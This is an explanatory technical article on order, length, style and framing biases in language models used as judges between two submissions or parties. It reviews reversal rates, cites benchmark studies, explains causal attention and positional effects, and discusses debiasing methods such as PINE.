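# Order, length, style and framing biases when a language model weighs two sides of a dispute

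## How does a language model compare two submissions, and when is its verdict biased?

A judge model is a language model used to compare texts or decide between parties. It receives two texts and instructions on what to look for, and it returns a verdict, usually with a few sentences of explanation. Most judge models grade chatbot answers, but some arbitration providers have begun to use them on disputes between people. In these disputes, each text is a submission that sets out one party's account, evidence and arguments. A human may or may not check the verdict.

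The verdict should rest on the merits, meaning the facts, evidence, rules and reasons that bear on the question. Presentation bias is any effect on the verdict from a feature of the submissions that is irrelevant to the merits, such as their order, padding, layout, or wording that doesn't change the facts.

### From grading chatbots to comparing parties

The practice got its name, "LLM-as-a-judge", from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to rank chatbots on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii, which have no answer key and are slow and expensive for humans to grade. So they had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers and checked its verdicts against those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 agreed with the human graders in 85% of votes, and the graders agreed with each other in 81%.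 Those figures exclude ties and cases in which GPT-4 contradicted itself when the answers were swapped. With both included, agreement on the first round of questions was 66% between GPT-4 and humans, and 63% among humans. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) notes that developers have since used pairwise verdicts for training as well as evaluation.

A typical prompt has four parts: the instructions, text A, text B and the form the verdict must take. Zheng and colleagues told the model to act as an impartial judge, listed criteria such as accuracy and depth, asked for a short explanation, and required it to end with a mark for A, B or a tie. In a tenancy dispute, the instructions would also state the question to decide, such as whether the landlord may keep the deposit, and texts A and B would be the landlord's and the tenant's submissions. The model reads all this as one continuous text, so one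 submission has to come first.

The prompt also included warnings against favouring either position and being swayed by length, but these did not always work. In one published example, GPT-4 compared two chatbots' explanations of business etiquette in Japan in both orders. Each time it preferred the answer that came first, on the ground that it was more detailed. Either justification reads sensibly by itself, so someone who saw only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

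In pairwise comparison, the model sees both texts in one prompt and picks the better one. In pointwise scoring, it scores each text separately, and the higher score wins. Pointwise scoring removes any effect of order, and it also seems to make the model less easily distracted by tone and length. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a judge model preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and then asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons and 9% of cases under pointwise scoring. The four judge models were open ones from 2024, two of them very small, so the gap between the methods matters more than the exact figures.

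Scoring each text separately often fails to distinguish texts of similar quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two models' scores for competing answers differed by averages of only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, yet both models still named winners when they saw the answers side by side. The scores may have missed a real difference, or the forced choice may have produced a preference where no difference existed. Separate scoring has a further problem in disputes, because a model that never sees the two submissions together cannot notice what one of them leaves out. A landlord's submission, for example, may look complete until one reads the tenant's, with its dated photographs.

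### Why the bias is hard to prove

Length bias is a preference for the longer text when the extra words add nothing of substance. If the longer submission wins 65 disputes out of 100, that alone does not establish length bias, because the longer submissions may have contained more evidence.

Collecting more verdicts will not settle the matter either. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this with a standard statistical model of comparisons. In it, the chance that text a, shown first, beats text b rises with

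(θa + c·xa) − (θb + c·xb) + κ

where θ is a text's true quality, x measures some feature such as elaboration, c is the judge model's taste for that feature, and κ is the advantage of standing first. Now add a little to the quality of every elaborate text and take the same amount off c. Every predicted verdict stays exactly as it was. The comparisons reveal only the sum θ + c·x, never its two parts. Xu and colleagues checked the result on 48 sets of real verdicts and found that they carried no information at all about c, even when the number of comparisons grew 26-fold. Order is the exception. One can show the same two texts both ways round, and so κ can be estimated.

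Correcting for length does harm when it removes more than bias. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, people rated the longer summaries higher. When Xu and colleagues corrected the verdicts for length, the share of the best summaries identified fell from 52% to 43%. A tribunal that marked down submissions simply for being long would likewise risk penalizing those that were long because they contained more evidence.

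There also isn't always a right answer to check against. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 two-party questions from US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. Between 46% and 54% of the time, three leading models of 2024 sided with the party that had won. That is close to guessing, but judges had also split over these cases, and we can't tell from these figures whether the models were biased, erratic or just facing hard questions.

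One way around these obstacles is to change only the irrelevant feature and see whether the verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automates this by having a second model rewrite one answer, for instance making it longer without adding content, while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. If the verdict changes, something other than the merits caused the change, so the test works without knowing which side deserved to win. However, a model that lengthens a text may add a new argument or make an existing one less clear. Swapping the order is the cleanest test of this type because it leaves the wording of both submissions unchanged.

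The other way is to use texts of equal quality, so that any consistent preference must come from presentation. Tripathi and colleagues produced answers that all obeyed the same three formatting instructions, checked this with a program, and restyled some of them, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judge models declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons, whereas their pointwise scores, given to each answer separately, were equal in 85% to 93% of cases. It is much harder to establish that two accounts of a dispute are equally good than that two answers follow the same formatting rules, so the first method will usually be more practical for disputes.

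### Reversal rate and first-place share

In an invented example, a judge model decides 100 disputes twice each, once with each party first, and must name a winner every time.

| Outcome over the two orders | Disputes | Verdicts for the first-placed party | Verdicts for the second-placed party |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same party wins both times | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Whoever is first wins both times | 15 | 30 | 0 |
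| Whoever is second wins both times | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | 90 |

The reversal rate is the share of cases in which swapping the order of the submissions changes the winner, here 20%. The first-place share is the share of all verdicts that go to the party in first position, here 110 out of 200, or 55%. A first-place share other than 50% indicates position bias, which is a net lean towards one of the two positions.

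The two quantities are linked. Let u be the share of cases that the first-placed party wins in both orders, and v the share that the second-placed party wins in both orders. A case that keeps its winner gives one of its two verdicts to the first place, so those cases contribute (1 − u − v)/2. The cases counted in u contribute all their verdicts and those counted in v none. Adding up,

first-place share = (1 − u − v)/2 + u = 1/2 + (u − v)/2

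while the reversal rate is u + v. With u = 0.15 and v = 0.05 this gives 55% and 20%, as in the table.

Position bias depends on the difference between u and v, while the reversal rate depends on their sum, so a judge model can have no position bias and still have a high reversal rate. If the 20 unstable disputes had split 10 to 10, the first-place share would be exactly 50%. An auditor who checked only for position bias would pass the model, even though its verdict changed with the order in one dispute in five. If there were 60 unstable disputes, split 30 to 30, the share would still be 50%, but the reversal rate would be 60%.

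Real verdicts show a similar pattern. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, the judges chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. They kept their verdict when the answers were swapped in only 64.8%. The remaining 16% are presumably cases with a tie in one order and a winner in the other, which the invented example rules out. Other studies report the same behaviour under other names. Zheng and colleagues report a judge's "consistency", and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports an "inconsistency rate" for judgments that don't reverse when the answers are swapped.

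### Variation between identical runs

A reversal may have nothing to do with order. Language models generate words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the output should in theory be fixed, but in practice it still varies somewhat, perhaps because of how providers' servers process requests.

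Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of chatbot answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the pair. At temperature zero, the figure dropped to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, these numbers mix randomness with the effect of order.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme kept the text identical, and their material is closer to a real dispute. They asked each model 500 legal questions, 20 times each, at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named each party the winner at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. One differing verdict in 20 is enough to count, so any two runs would disagree much less often than these percentages. A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the model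 had weighed the same arguments differently.

Such variation alone could explain the whole reversal rate in the invented example. Suppose that order has no effect and that on every run the judge model picks the party it favours with probability p. Two runs then disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is about 20% when p is 0.89. This probability never exceeds one half, so, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) concludes, a reversal rate below 50% cannot by itself distinguish noise from mild position bias. The evidence of a lean in the example is the split of 15 to 5, but it is not overwhelming, because twenty tosses of a fair coin come out at least as lopsided about 4% of the time.

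Variation between runs therefore has to be measured separately, by repeating the same prompt in the same order. If a party wins with probability p₁ when it is placed first and p₂ when it is placed second, the reversal rate exceeds the average rate of disagreement between identical runs by (p₁ − p₂)², while the first-place share differs from one half by (p₁ − p₂)/2. If being placed first raises a party's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the first-place share rises from 50% to 60%, but the reversal rate is only 4 points above the rate of disagreement between identical runs.

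Ye and colleagues measured how often a model's verdict changed when the order was swapped and when nothing was changed. ChatGPT's verdict changed in 43.4% of cases with a swap and 9.4% without one. For GPT-4-Turbo, the figures were 18.2% and 14.4%. Most of GPT-4-Turbo's reversals would apparently have occurred without the swap, but the 3.8-point gap is roughly what an order effect of nearly 20 points would produce.

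A model can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement across repeated runs of any judge in the study (0.992), but it also had one of the worst scores for position bias, leaning towards the same position every time.

### What changes when the texts are opposing submissions

Nearly all these measurements come from chatbot answers, which differ considerably from submissions in a dispute. Two chatbot answers can both be good, and neither was written to defeat the other, whereas opposing submissions contradict each other on purpose. Each party selects its facts, and the second to write has often read the first's submission, so swapping the order may make the reply harder to follow as well as change its position. Disputes also have rules that grading lacks, notably the burden of proof, which determines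 who should lose when the evidence is even. A verdict that favors one party because of such a rule is a verdict on the merits.

A tie may also be unavailable. A tribunal can sometimes divide a sum of money, but it must decide an eviction case for one side or the other. Zheng and colleagues proposed asking twice, with the order swapped, and declaring a tie if the verdicts conflict. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) reports that developers widely adopted the swap when generating training data. *mimeo* (2026), which used several judge models to compare answers, points out that when ties are allowed, 50% is not the right benchmark for agreement between orders, because the chance level depends on how often each judge calls a tie. Rates from such tests therefore do not carry over directly to a judge model that must name a winner.

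A wrong verdict in a dispute also harms the loser. For someone ranking chatbots, the effect of order evens out over thousands of randomly ordered comparisons, and a wrong verdict between two near-equal answers barely matters. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that contribute most to measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering the ranking. But a party with only one case has nothing to average over, and the parties to a dispute most need a reason for the result when the case is close. Courts have taken a strict view of deciding disputes by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall that Virginia's Supreme Court permanently removed from the bench a judge who had settled a child custody question by tossing a coin.

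## Does the text that comes first have an advantage?

In early tests from 2023, the first text had a large advantage. Newer judge models favour either position less, and some favour the second, but many still change their verdict when the order changes. Almost all of this evidence comes from comparisons of chatbot answers.

### The 2023 test

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of order on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions they had written to rank chatbots. They had GPT-3.5 answer the first part of each question twice, with enough randomness to make the two answers differ. Three judge models then compared each pair of answers in both orders.

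| Judge model | Same verdict in both orders | Verdict changed, favouring the first answer | Verdict changed, favouring the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The remaining few per cent are replies in the wrong format. GPT-4's reversals split 24 to 4 in favour of the first answer, and those of Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, split 60 to 0. Random variation between runs would have produced about as many reversals in one direction as in the other.

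Zheng and colleagues deliberately used hard material. They note that the paired answers were very similar and that even people could not always tell them apart, so the percentages would be lower for an ordinary mix of good and bad answers.

### Fifteen judge models and three measures

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, with 15 judge models and more than 150,000 judgments. They used MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software design tasks. Each comparison was between a fixed reference answer and an answer from another model.

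They measured three things. Repetition stability is the average share of runs in which a model returns its most common verdict on an unchanged prompt. Position consistency is the share of cases in which the same answer wins in both orders. Preference fairness shows which place gains from the reversals, on a scale from −1 (the first place wins every case) to 1 (the second place wins every case). Its formula reduces to v − u in the notation used earlier for the reversal rate.

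The results for GPT-4o on MT-Bench show why all three measures are needed. The model practically always repeated its verdict when the prompt stayed the same, but changed it in 24% of cases when the answers swapped places. Its fairness score was −0.12, so about 18% of cases went to whichever answer came first and 6% to whichever came second. Noise can explain little of this, so order seems to have helped the first answer in some pairs and the second in others.

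Among the 15 models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most consistent on MT-Bench, at 82%, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the least consistent, at 57%. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku kept the same winner in only 23% of cases, and nearly all its reversals favoured the second answer. Prompt length made almost no difference. That is mildly reassuring for disputes, but chatbot answers are short, so the finding may not hold for submissions that run to dozens of pages with exhibits.

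### Two studies from 2026 that seem to disagree

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) concludes that position bias has become negligible. Soumik tested five judge models from April to June 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta.

Part of the study uses a controlled dataset of 375 pairs of answers, built on 50 questions about mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. Each group of pairs isolates one feature:

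- Order: 50 pairs in which both texts are identical.
- Length: 50 pairs of a short answer and a padded version of it, plus 25 pairs of a full answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length.
- Layout: 50 pairs with the same content in plain prose and with headings, lists and bold type, each shown in both orders.
- Authorship: 150 pairs of answers by different models.

The expected verdict is a tie, except in the 25 cut pairs, where the full answer should win. The bias score is the share of verdicts favouring the feature minus the share against it, so it runs from −1 to 1. For position, no model scored more than 0.04 from zero, which is a net difference of two verdicts across 50 pairs.

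Yagubyan, in contrast, reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A fair coin tossed 29 times would split at least that unevenly about once in 40 attempts. GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29, which is well within the range of chance, although three of the other twelve were ties.

Soumik's and Yagubyan's prompts both let the model call a tie. The more important difference between the studies is in the texts. A model can notice that two texts are identical and call a tie without weighing anything. Zheng and colleagues found that their judge models always did this, but Claude v1 reversed three quarters of its verdicts on answers that were merely similar. A model can therefore score near zero for position bias on identical texts and still be severely biased on different ones.

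Newer models behave similarly. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash pairs of identical answers, and both models called a tie in either order. But when one answer carried source labels and citation markers, order affected the verdict.

Soumik's own results on real answers suggest the same. Soumik had the five models compare 400 pairs from MT-Bench, first in one order and then in both, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. The table below shows the increase in ties. The last column comes from *Reliability without Validity*, which tested the same models separately on MT-Bench answers and reports how far the first-place share was from 50%, but not the direction.

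| Judge model | Ties in one order (Soumik) | Ties after comparing both orders (Soumik) | Distance of first-place share from 50% (*Reliability without Validity*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 14% | 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24% | 33% | 0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 21% | 4.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 17% | 5.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 13% | 12.5 points |

Some of the added ties came from a model naming a winner in one order and calling a tie in the other, so there were fewer full reversals than added ties. Even so, order had a considerable effect on these models' verdicts. Soumik acknowledges this by distinguishing position bias from "position sensitivity", which is close to the distinction between position bias and the reversal rate.

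The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash are hard to reconcile. If a model must name a winner, a first-place share 12.5 percentage points away from 50% means that order decides at least 25% of cases, but only 13% of Soumik's pairs ended in a tie. Different prompts or a different treatment of ties could explain the gap. A position-bias figure is therefore of little use without the prompt and texts that produced it.

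Yagubyan's result is also weaker than it appears. The paper defines answer A as the one presented first, but also says that GPT-4o-mini always wrote A, GPT-4o always wrote B, and the order was shuffled between trials. On one question all 50 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts were A, and on another all 50 were B. If A meant the first position, the model must have always chosen the first answer on one question and the second on the other, regardless of content. It seems more likely that A marked the author. In that case, the 21 questions would show GPT-4o-mini preferring its own answers, or simply judging them better, and Yagubyan mentions self-preference as a possible explanation.

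*Reliability without Validity* also covers these two models and puts GPT-4o-mini 4.7 points from even and GPT-4.1-mini 5.0 points. Those gaps are above zero but far smaller than 21 out of 29 suggests. The two studies do not contradict each other, because Soumik measured a situation in which order has little chance to matter, and Yagubyan's design cannot separate the effect of order from that of authorship.

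### Judge models released in 2026

The most recent models in *Reliability without Validity* date from February and March 2026. On 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 points from an even split, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 3.8 and GPT-5.4 was 8.3. Before the test, the researchers predicted that three models built to reason at length before answering (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) would all stay within 5 points, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

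*LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how judge models rate chatbot answers that contain advertising, gives reason to doubt that the problem has gone away, despite the figure for Claude Opus 4.6. When the two versions changed places, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on which was better 30% to 32% of the time, averaged over the different criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 27% to 28% of the time. On single criteria the rate ranged from 12% to 47%. These rates include changes to or from a tie, which can happen easily, and some of the changes may be variation between identical runs. Still, a model that was almost perfectly balanced on one set of texts gave unstable verdicts on another.

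GPT-5.4, by contrast, was the least balanced of the 2026 models in *Reliability without Validity*, but in *LLMAdBench* it was the only one of eight judge models with no clear lean in either condition (answers with labelled or unlabelled advertising).

Some evidence points the other way. *AgentLens* (2026) used a judge model to review the work of coding agents, which are programs that write and test software with little supervision. The researchers swapped the order in two comparisons, one between closely matched agents and one between a strong agent and a much weaker one. All five of their metrics still pointed in the same direction. They conclude that order effects are secondary in such aggregate checks, though not absent. This result is encouraging for finding out which agent is better overall, but it is only weak evidence that any single verdict is stable.

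### Why some models favour the second text

Position bias can favour either the first or the second text. In *BayesJudge* (2026), several judge models compared machine-written summaries from SummEval. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts in 908 comparisons. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. GPT-4o-mini, which supposedly favours the first answer, chose the second in 273 of its 329 order-dependent comparisons. DeepSeek V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons, and they were more evenly divided.

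A model's preference for the first or second answer can also change with the task. In the study by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4 showed almost no preference on MT-Bench (0.02) but favoured the first answer on DevBench (−0.13). Claude 3.5 Sonnet also showed almost no preference on MT-Bench (0.01) but favoured the second answer on DevBench (0.22). In a supplementary test, Llama 4 Scout kept the same winner when the answers were swapped in 79% of cases on MT-Bench but only 12% on DevBench, where almost every reversal favoured the second answer. Only one of the benchmarks allowed ties, and the paper is inconsistent about which one, so we cannot tell how much the tie option contributed to these differences.

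Small changes to the prompt can affect this bias as much as the task does. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants, the share of cases in which Claude v1 favoured whichever answer came first fell from 75% to 11.2%, while the share in which it favoured whichever came second rose from zero to 28.7%. Much of its preference had apparently been for the label "Assistant A" rather than for the first position. The new names barely changed GPT-4's results. Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt changed GPT-3.5 from strongly favouring the first answer to favouring the second less strongly.

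None of these studies establishes why the direction of the bias differs. Zheng and colleagues suspected the training data or the way models read from left to right. Reading from left to right may well explain why order matters at all, but it cannot by itself explain why two models that both read this way lean in opposite directions, or why one model changes direction with the task. Differences in training are a plausible reason the two models differ, but the companies do not publish enough about their training to check.

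A tribunal therefore could not offset the bias with a standing rule, such as always placing the claimant second, because the rule might help with one model and type of case and do harm with another. Testing the model on chatbot answers also would not show which party the order favours in, say, a tenancy dispute.

### More than two texts

Some disputes have three or more sides, such as when a homeowner, a builder and an insurer blame each other for a leak. Of the studies covered here, only Shi and colleagues tested a choice among three options. They asked four judge models to pick the best of three answers, using three orders so that each answer appeared once in each position. A verdict counted as consistent only if the same answer won in all three orders.

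| Judge model | Consistent with two answers | Consistent with three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 34% |

Consistency fell for all four models and halved for the weakest. Some drop is inevitable, because a model has more chances to contradict itself across three orders than across two. A model that picked its winner at random would be consistent half the time with two answers and one time in nine with three. By that standard, the three stronger models stayed fairly consistent.

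It is unclear which place benefits. Shi and colleagues treated the second and third places as one when they calculated preference fairness, so their results don't show whether a party is worse off in the middle or at the end. They also tested only three lists of three answers.

### Order matters most in close cases

The first place may give every text the same small push and still have very different effects. Take the statistical model that Xu and colleagues used, in which standing first adds a fixed amount κ to a text's advantage, and let the chance of winning follow the usual logistic curve. If d is the difference in quality between one party's submission and the other's, that party wins with probability

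1 / (1 + e^−(d + κ)) when it is first, and 1 / (1 + e^−(d − κ)) when it is second.

With κ = 0.4 and two equally good submissions (d = 0), a party wins about 60% of the time from first place and 40% from second. With d = 2, the stronger party wins 92% of the time from first place and 83% from second. With d = 4, the figures are 99% and 97%. κ is the same in all three cases, but order changes the win rate most when the submissions are close in quality.

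Zheng and colleagues observed this pattern when they had GPT-4 compare GPT-3.5 with three other chatbots. Against Claude v1, which was of similar quality, 67.5% of verdicts were the same in both orders. Against Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model, the figure was 73.8%. Against LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to hold a conversation and often produced poor answers, it was 98.8%. The trend is steep, though it is based on only three pairs of chatbots.

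Shi and colleagues found the same relationship in every judge model they examined, and they say the quality gap between the answers strongly influences position bias. But their measure of the gap is not fully independent of the reversals, because they calculated it from the judge models' own verdicts and counted each reversal as a tie. If a judge model reverses itself on six questions out of ten and picks the same chatbot on the other four, that chatbot's win rate is (4 + 3)/10, or 70%, because each tie counts as half a win. That is 20 points from even, although the chatbot never lost in both orders. Without the reversals, the gap could have been as large as 50 points. Frequent reversals therefore keep the measured gap small, so part of the correlation comes from how the gap was calculated.

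Overall, consistency depends more on which model is the judge than on the quality gap. In a regression that pooled both sets of tasks, removing the gap increased the unexplained variation in consistency by 13%, while removing the judge model's identity increased it by 34%. Removing the type of task increased it by only 2%. On MT-Bench alone, the gap and the judge model's identity mattered about equally. Choosing a better judge model may therefore help the parties more than one would expect from the emphasis on close cases.

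Order can change the verdict even when one answer is clearly better. LLMBar is a set of pairs in which one answer is plainly better but the other is superficially attractive. When Soumik counted conflicting verdicts as ties, GPT-4o's accuracy on it fell from 73% to 62%. In roughly one pair in nine, the model had found the right answer in one order but failed to confirm it in the other. The other four models' accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 7.5 percentage points. The verdict's stability depends on how evenly matched the two sides seem to the judge model. A dispute that an experienced housing lawyer would find easy may seem evenly matched to a model that is swayed by the weaker party's confident tone.

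The effect of order also depends on the type of question. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, verdicts were the same in both orders for 86% of mathematics and coding questions, but for only 42% of writing questions and 36% of humanities questions. They add that the confident verdicts on mathematics were often wrong. A dispute about whether an invoice adds up is probably more like the mathematics and coding questions, and one about whether a landlord gave reasonable notice is probably more like the writing and humanities questions.

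With opposing submissions, it is reasonable to expect that order will rarely rescue a hopeless case but may well decide an even one. This is an expectation rather than a finding, because "close" means something different in chatbot comparisons and in disputes. Two GPT-3.5 answers to the same question are close because their text is nearly the same, whereas two submissions in a dispute may share hardly a sentence and still be evenly matched, because each has good evidence for an incompatible account. Those differences might give a judge model more basis for a decision, or they might make the conflict harder to resolve. Tests on legal arguments are a better guide to this than chatbot comparisons.

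If order affects close disputes more than clear ones, an average over all disputes will understate the problem. Suppose that 90 disputes out of 100 are clear and their verdicts never change with the order, while the other 10 are close and their verdicts change 40% of the time. The overall reversal rate is only 4%, but the parties in a close dispute face ten times that risk. Parties also tend to settle or abandon one-sided disputes, so those that reach a decision may be closer than average. Anyone who tests a model for judging disputes should report the reversal rate for close cases separately and have people, rather than the model, decide which cases are close.

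## Why would order matter to a model that has both texts in front of it?

A judge model has both submissions in its prompt, but it processes them in one direction, so it can use the first when processing the second but not the reverse. Researchers attribute position bias to this asymmetry, to the way models track the distance between words, and to patterns learned in training. Experiments give some support to all three explanations, but they don't yet let anyone predict from a model's design which party it will favour.

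### One-way reading

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. It then updates these lists in a series of layers, often several dozen. Within each layer, a step called attention lets tokens take in information from other tokens. In the sentence "The tenant returned the keys because she had moved out", attention adds information about the tenant to the numbers for "she".

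Attention computes a weighted average:

new content of token i = sum of wᵢⱼ × (content of token j), for all j ≤ i

The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for tokens that the model treats as more relevant. The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Developers use the mask because they train models to predict the next token, and without it the model could copy that token from the input.

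Suppose a landlord's submission comes first and relies on photographs of a stained carpet. The tenant replies that the photographs were taken before her tenancy. The model can use the landlord's account when processing her reply, but no layer can use her reply when processing the landlord's account. Only the tokens after both submissions, including those of the verdict, can draw on both in full. This asymmetry could favour either party. The tenant's reply may gain from being read in context, or the landlord's version of events may colour how the model reads it.

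### How influence builds up on early text

Early text can gain influence because later tokens absorb its content. In a prompt simplified to three tokens, the first is the landlord's submission, the second is the tenant's, and the third is the point at which the model gives its verdict. Each token gives equal weight to itself and every token before it. After one layer, a third of the verdict token's content comes from each of the three. But half of the tenant's token now comes from the landlord's submission, so in the second layer the landlord's content reaches the verdict both directly and through the tenant's token. The landlord's share rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%, and the tenant's falls to (0 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 28%.

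| Layers | Landlord, equal weights | Tenant, equal weights | Landlord, weight halves with each step back | Tenant, weight halves with each step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 14% | 29% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 32% | 35% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 48% | 33% |

The rest is the verdict token's own content. The weights in this example don't depend on what the parties wrote, so the landlord's lead comes entirely from being placed first.

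Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a network made only of causal attention, with mild limits on the size of its weights, every token's content converges on the first token as layers are added, whatever the text is about.

The last two columns of the table include a second effect, from the position encoding that tells a model how far apart tokens are. The most popular type, rotary position encoding (RoPE), tends to reduce the weight of distant tokens. The verdict comes at the end of the prompt, so this favours the second submission. In the example, the tenant's submission has twice the weight of the landlord's after one layer, but the landlord's has more by the third.

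Wu and colleagues derive which position has the most influence under a simple encoding in which weights shrink exponentially with distance. It lies about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back, where t rises with the number of layers and m is the steepness of the decay. More layers move this position towards the start of the prompt, and a steeper decay moves it towards the end. RoPE's decay is much gentler than the halving in the example.

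They also trained small attention-only networks on a matching task. Each network received eight labelled items and had to return the label of the one that matched a final query. Although the match was equally likely to be in any position during training, the networks favoured early items, and deeper networks did so more strongly. Both types of position encoding reduced this preference. These experiments changed the design and held the data constant, so they are good evidence that design can cause position bias, at least in very small networks.

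### From the example to real models

Influence in real language models does not collapse onto the first token. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains this by residual connections, which add each layer's result to a token's existing content instead of replacing it. If each token in the equal-weights example keeps half its content unchanged in every layer, the shares after three layers are 45% for the landlord, 25% for the tenant and 30% for the verdict token. The landlord's share is now 1.8 times the tenant's, down from about 4.5 times, and the tenant's text, in the middle, now has the least influence.

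Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with ten open models of between 3 billion and 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They measured how strongly each input token affected the prediction of the next token. The average gap between predicted and measured influence was 9% of the text's length, compared with 62% for a calculation without residual connections. When they changed the strength of attention in six models, influence shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons. However, they did not measure verdicts, and they leave the link between influence and task performance for future work.

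Researchers disagree about what favours late text. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found that text at both ends of the prompt had high influence in an untrained 24-layer model. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, so Chowdhury attributes the influence of late text to residual connections. The pattern persisted after ordinary training on text. But the strong influence at the end was limited to the final token before training, and to roughly the last 10% to 15% of the text afterwards. In a judge prompt, that stretch may contain the request for a verdict as well as the end of the second submission.

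The start of the prompt usually contains instructions, too. Chowdhury's formula for equal weights without residual connections puts the influence of text at relative position x, after H layers, at

(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

If the instructions fill the first tenth of the prompt and the submissions split the rest equally, two layers give 33% of the influence to the instructions, 55% to the first submission and 12% to the second. With three layers, the figures are 60%, 38% and 2%. The first submission keeps far more influence than the second, but both lose influence to the instructions as layers are added. In real models, influence also depends on content, so these percentages only illustrate the direction of the effect.

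### Making attention symmetrical

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* by changing how attention works in judge models. They argue that only causal attention and position encoding can cause position bias in a standard model, because every other part processes a token the same way wherever it appears.

Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, lets each text draw on the other, but keeps the causal mask within each text so that word order still counts. It also replaces the positions in the prompt with new ones. When the tokens of one text draw on the other, PINE treats their own text as the later one. For the verdict tokens, it calculates how relevant each text is without any position encoding, and places the more relevant text closer. This calculation doesn't depend on the original order, so they can prove that the output is the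 same whichever text comes first. When they added up relevance over a text's tokens instead of averaging it, length bias replaced position bias.

PINE was tested on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics and coding pairs for five of the nine models.

| Judge model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Random order | PINE |
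|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE improves these models' accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points over random order. But accuracy in random order should be close to the average of the first two columns, and for three of the models it is lower than both. Compared with that average, PINE's gains range from almost nothing to about 6 points. Across all of RewardBench, the reported gains are smaller: eight models gained between 0.6 and 5.1 points, and Qwen 1.5 72B lost about a point.

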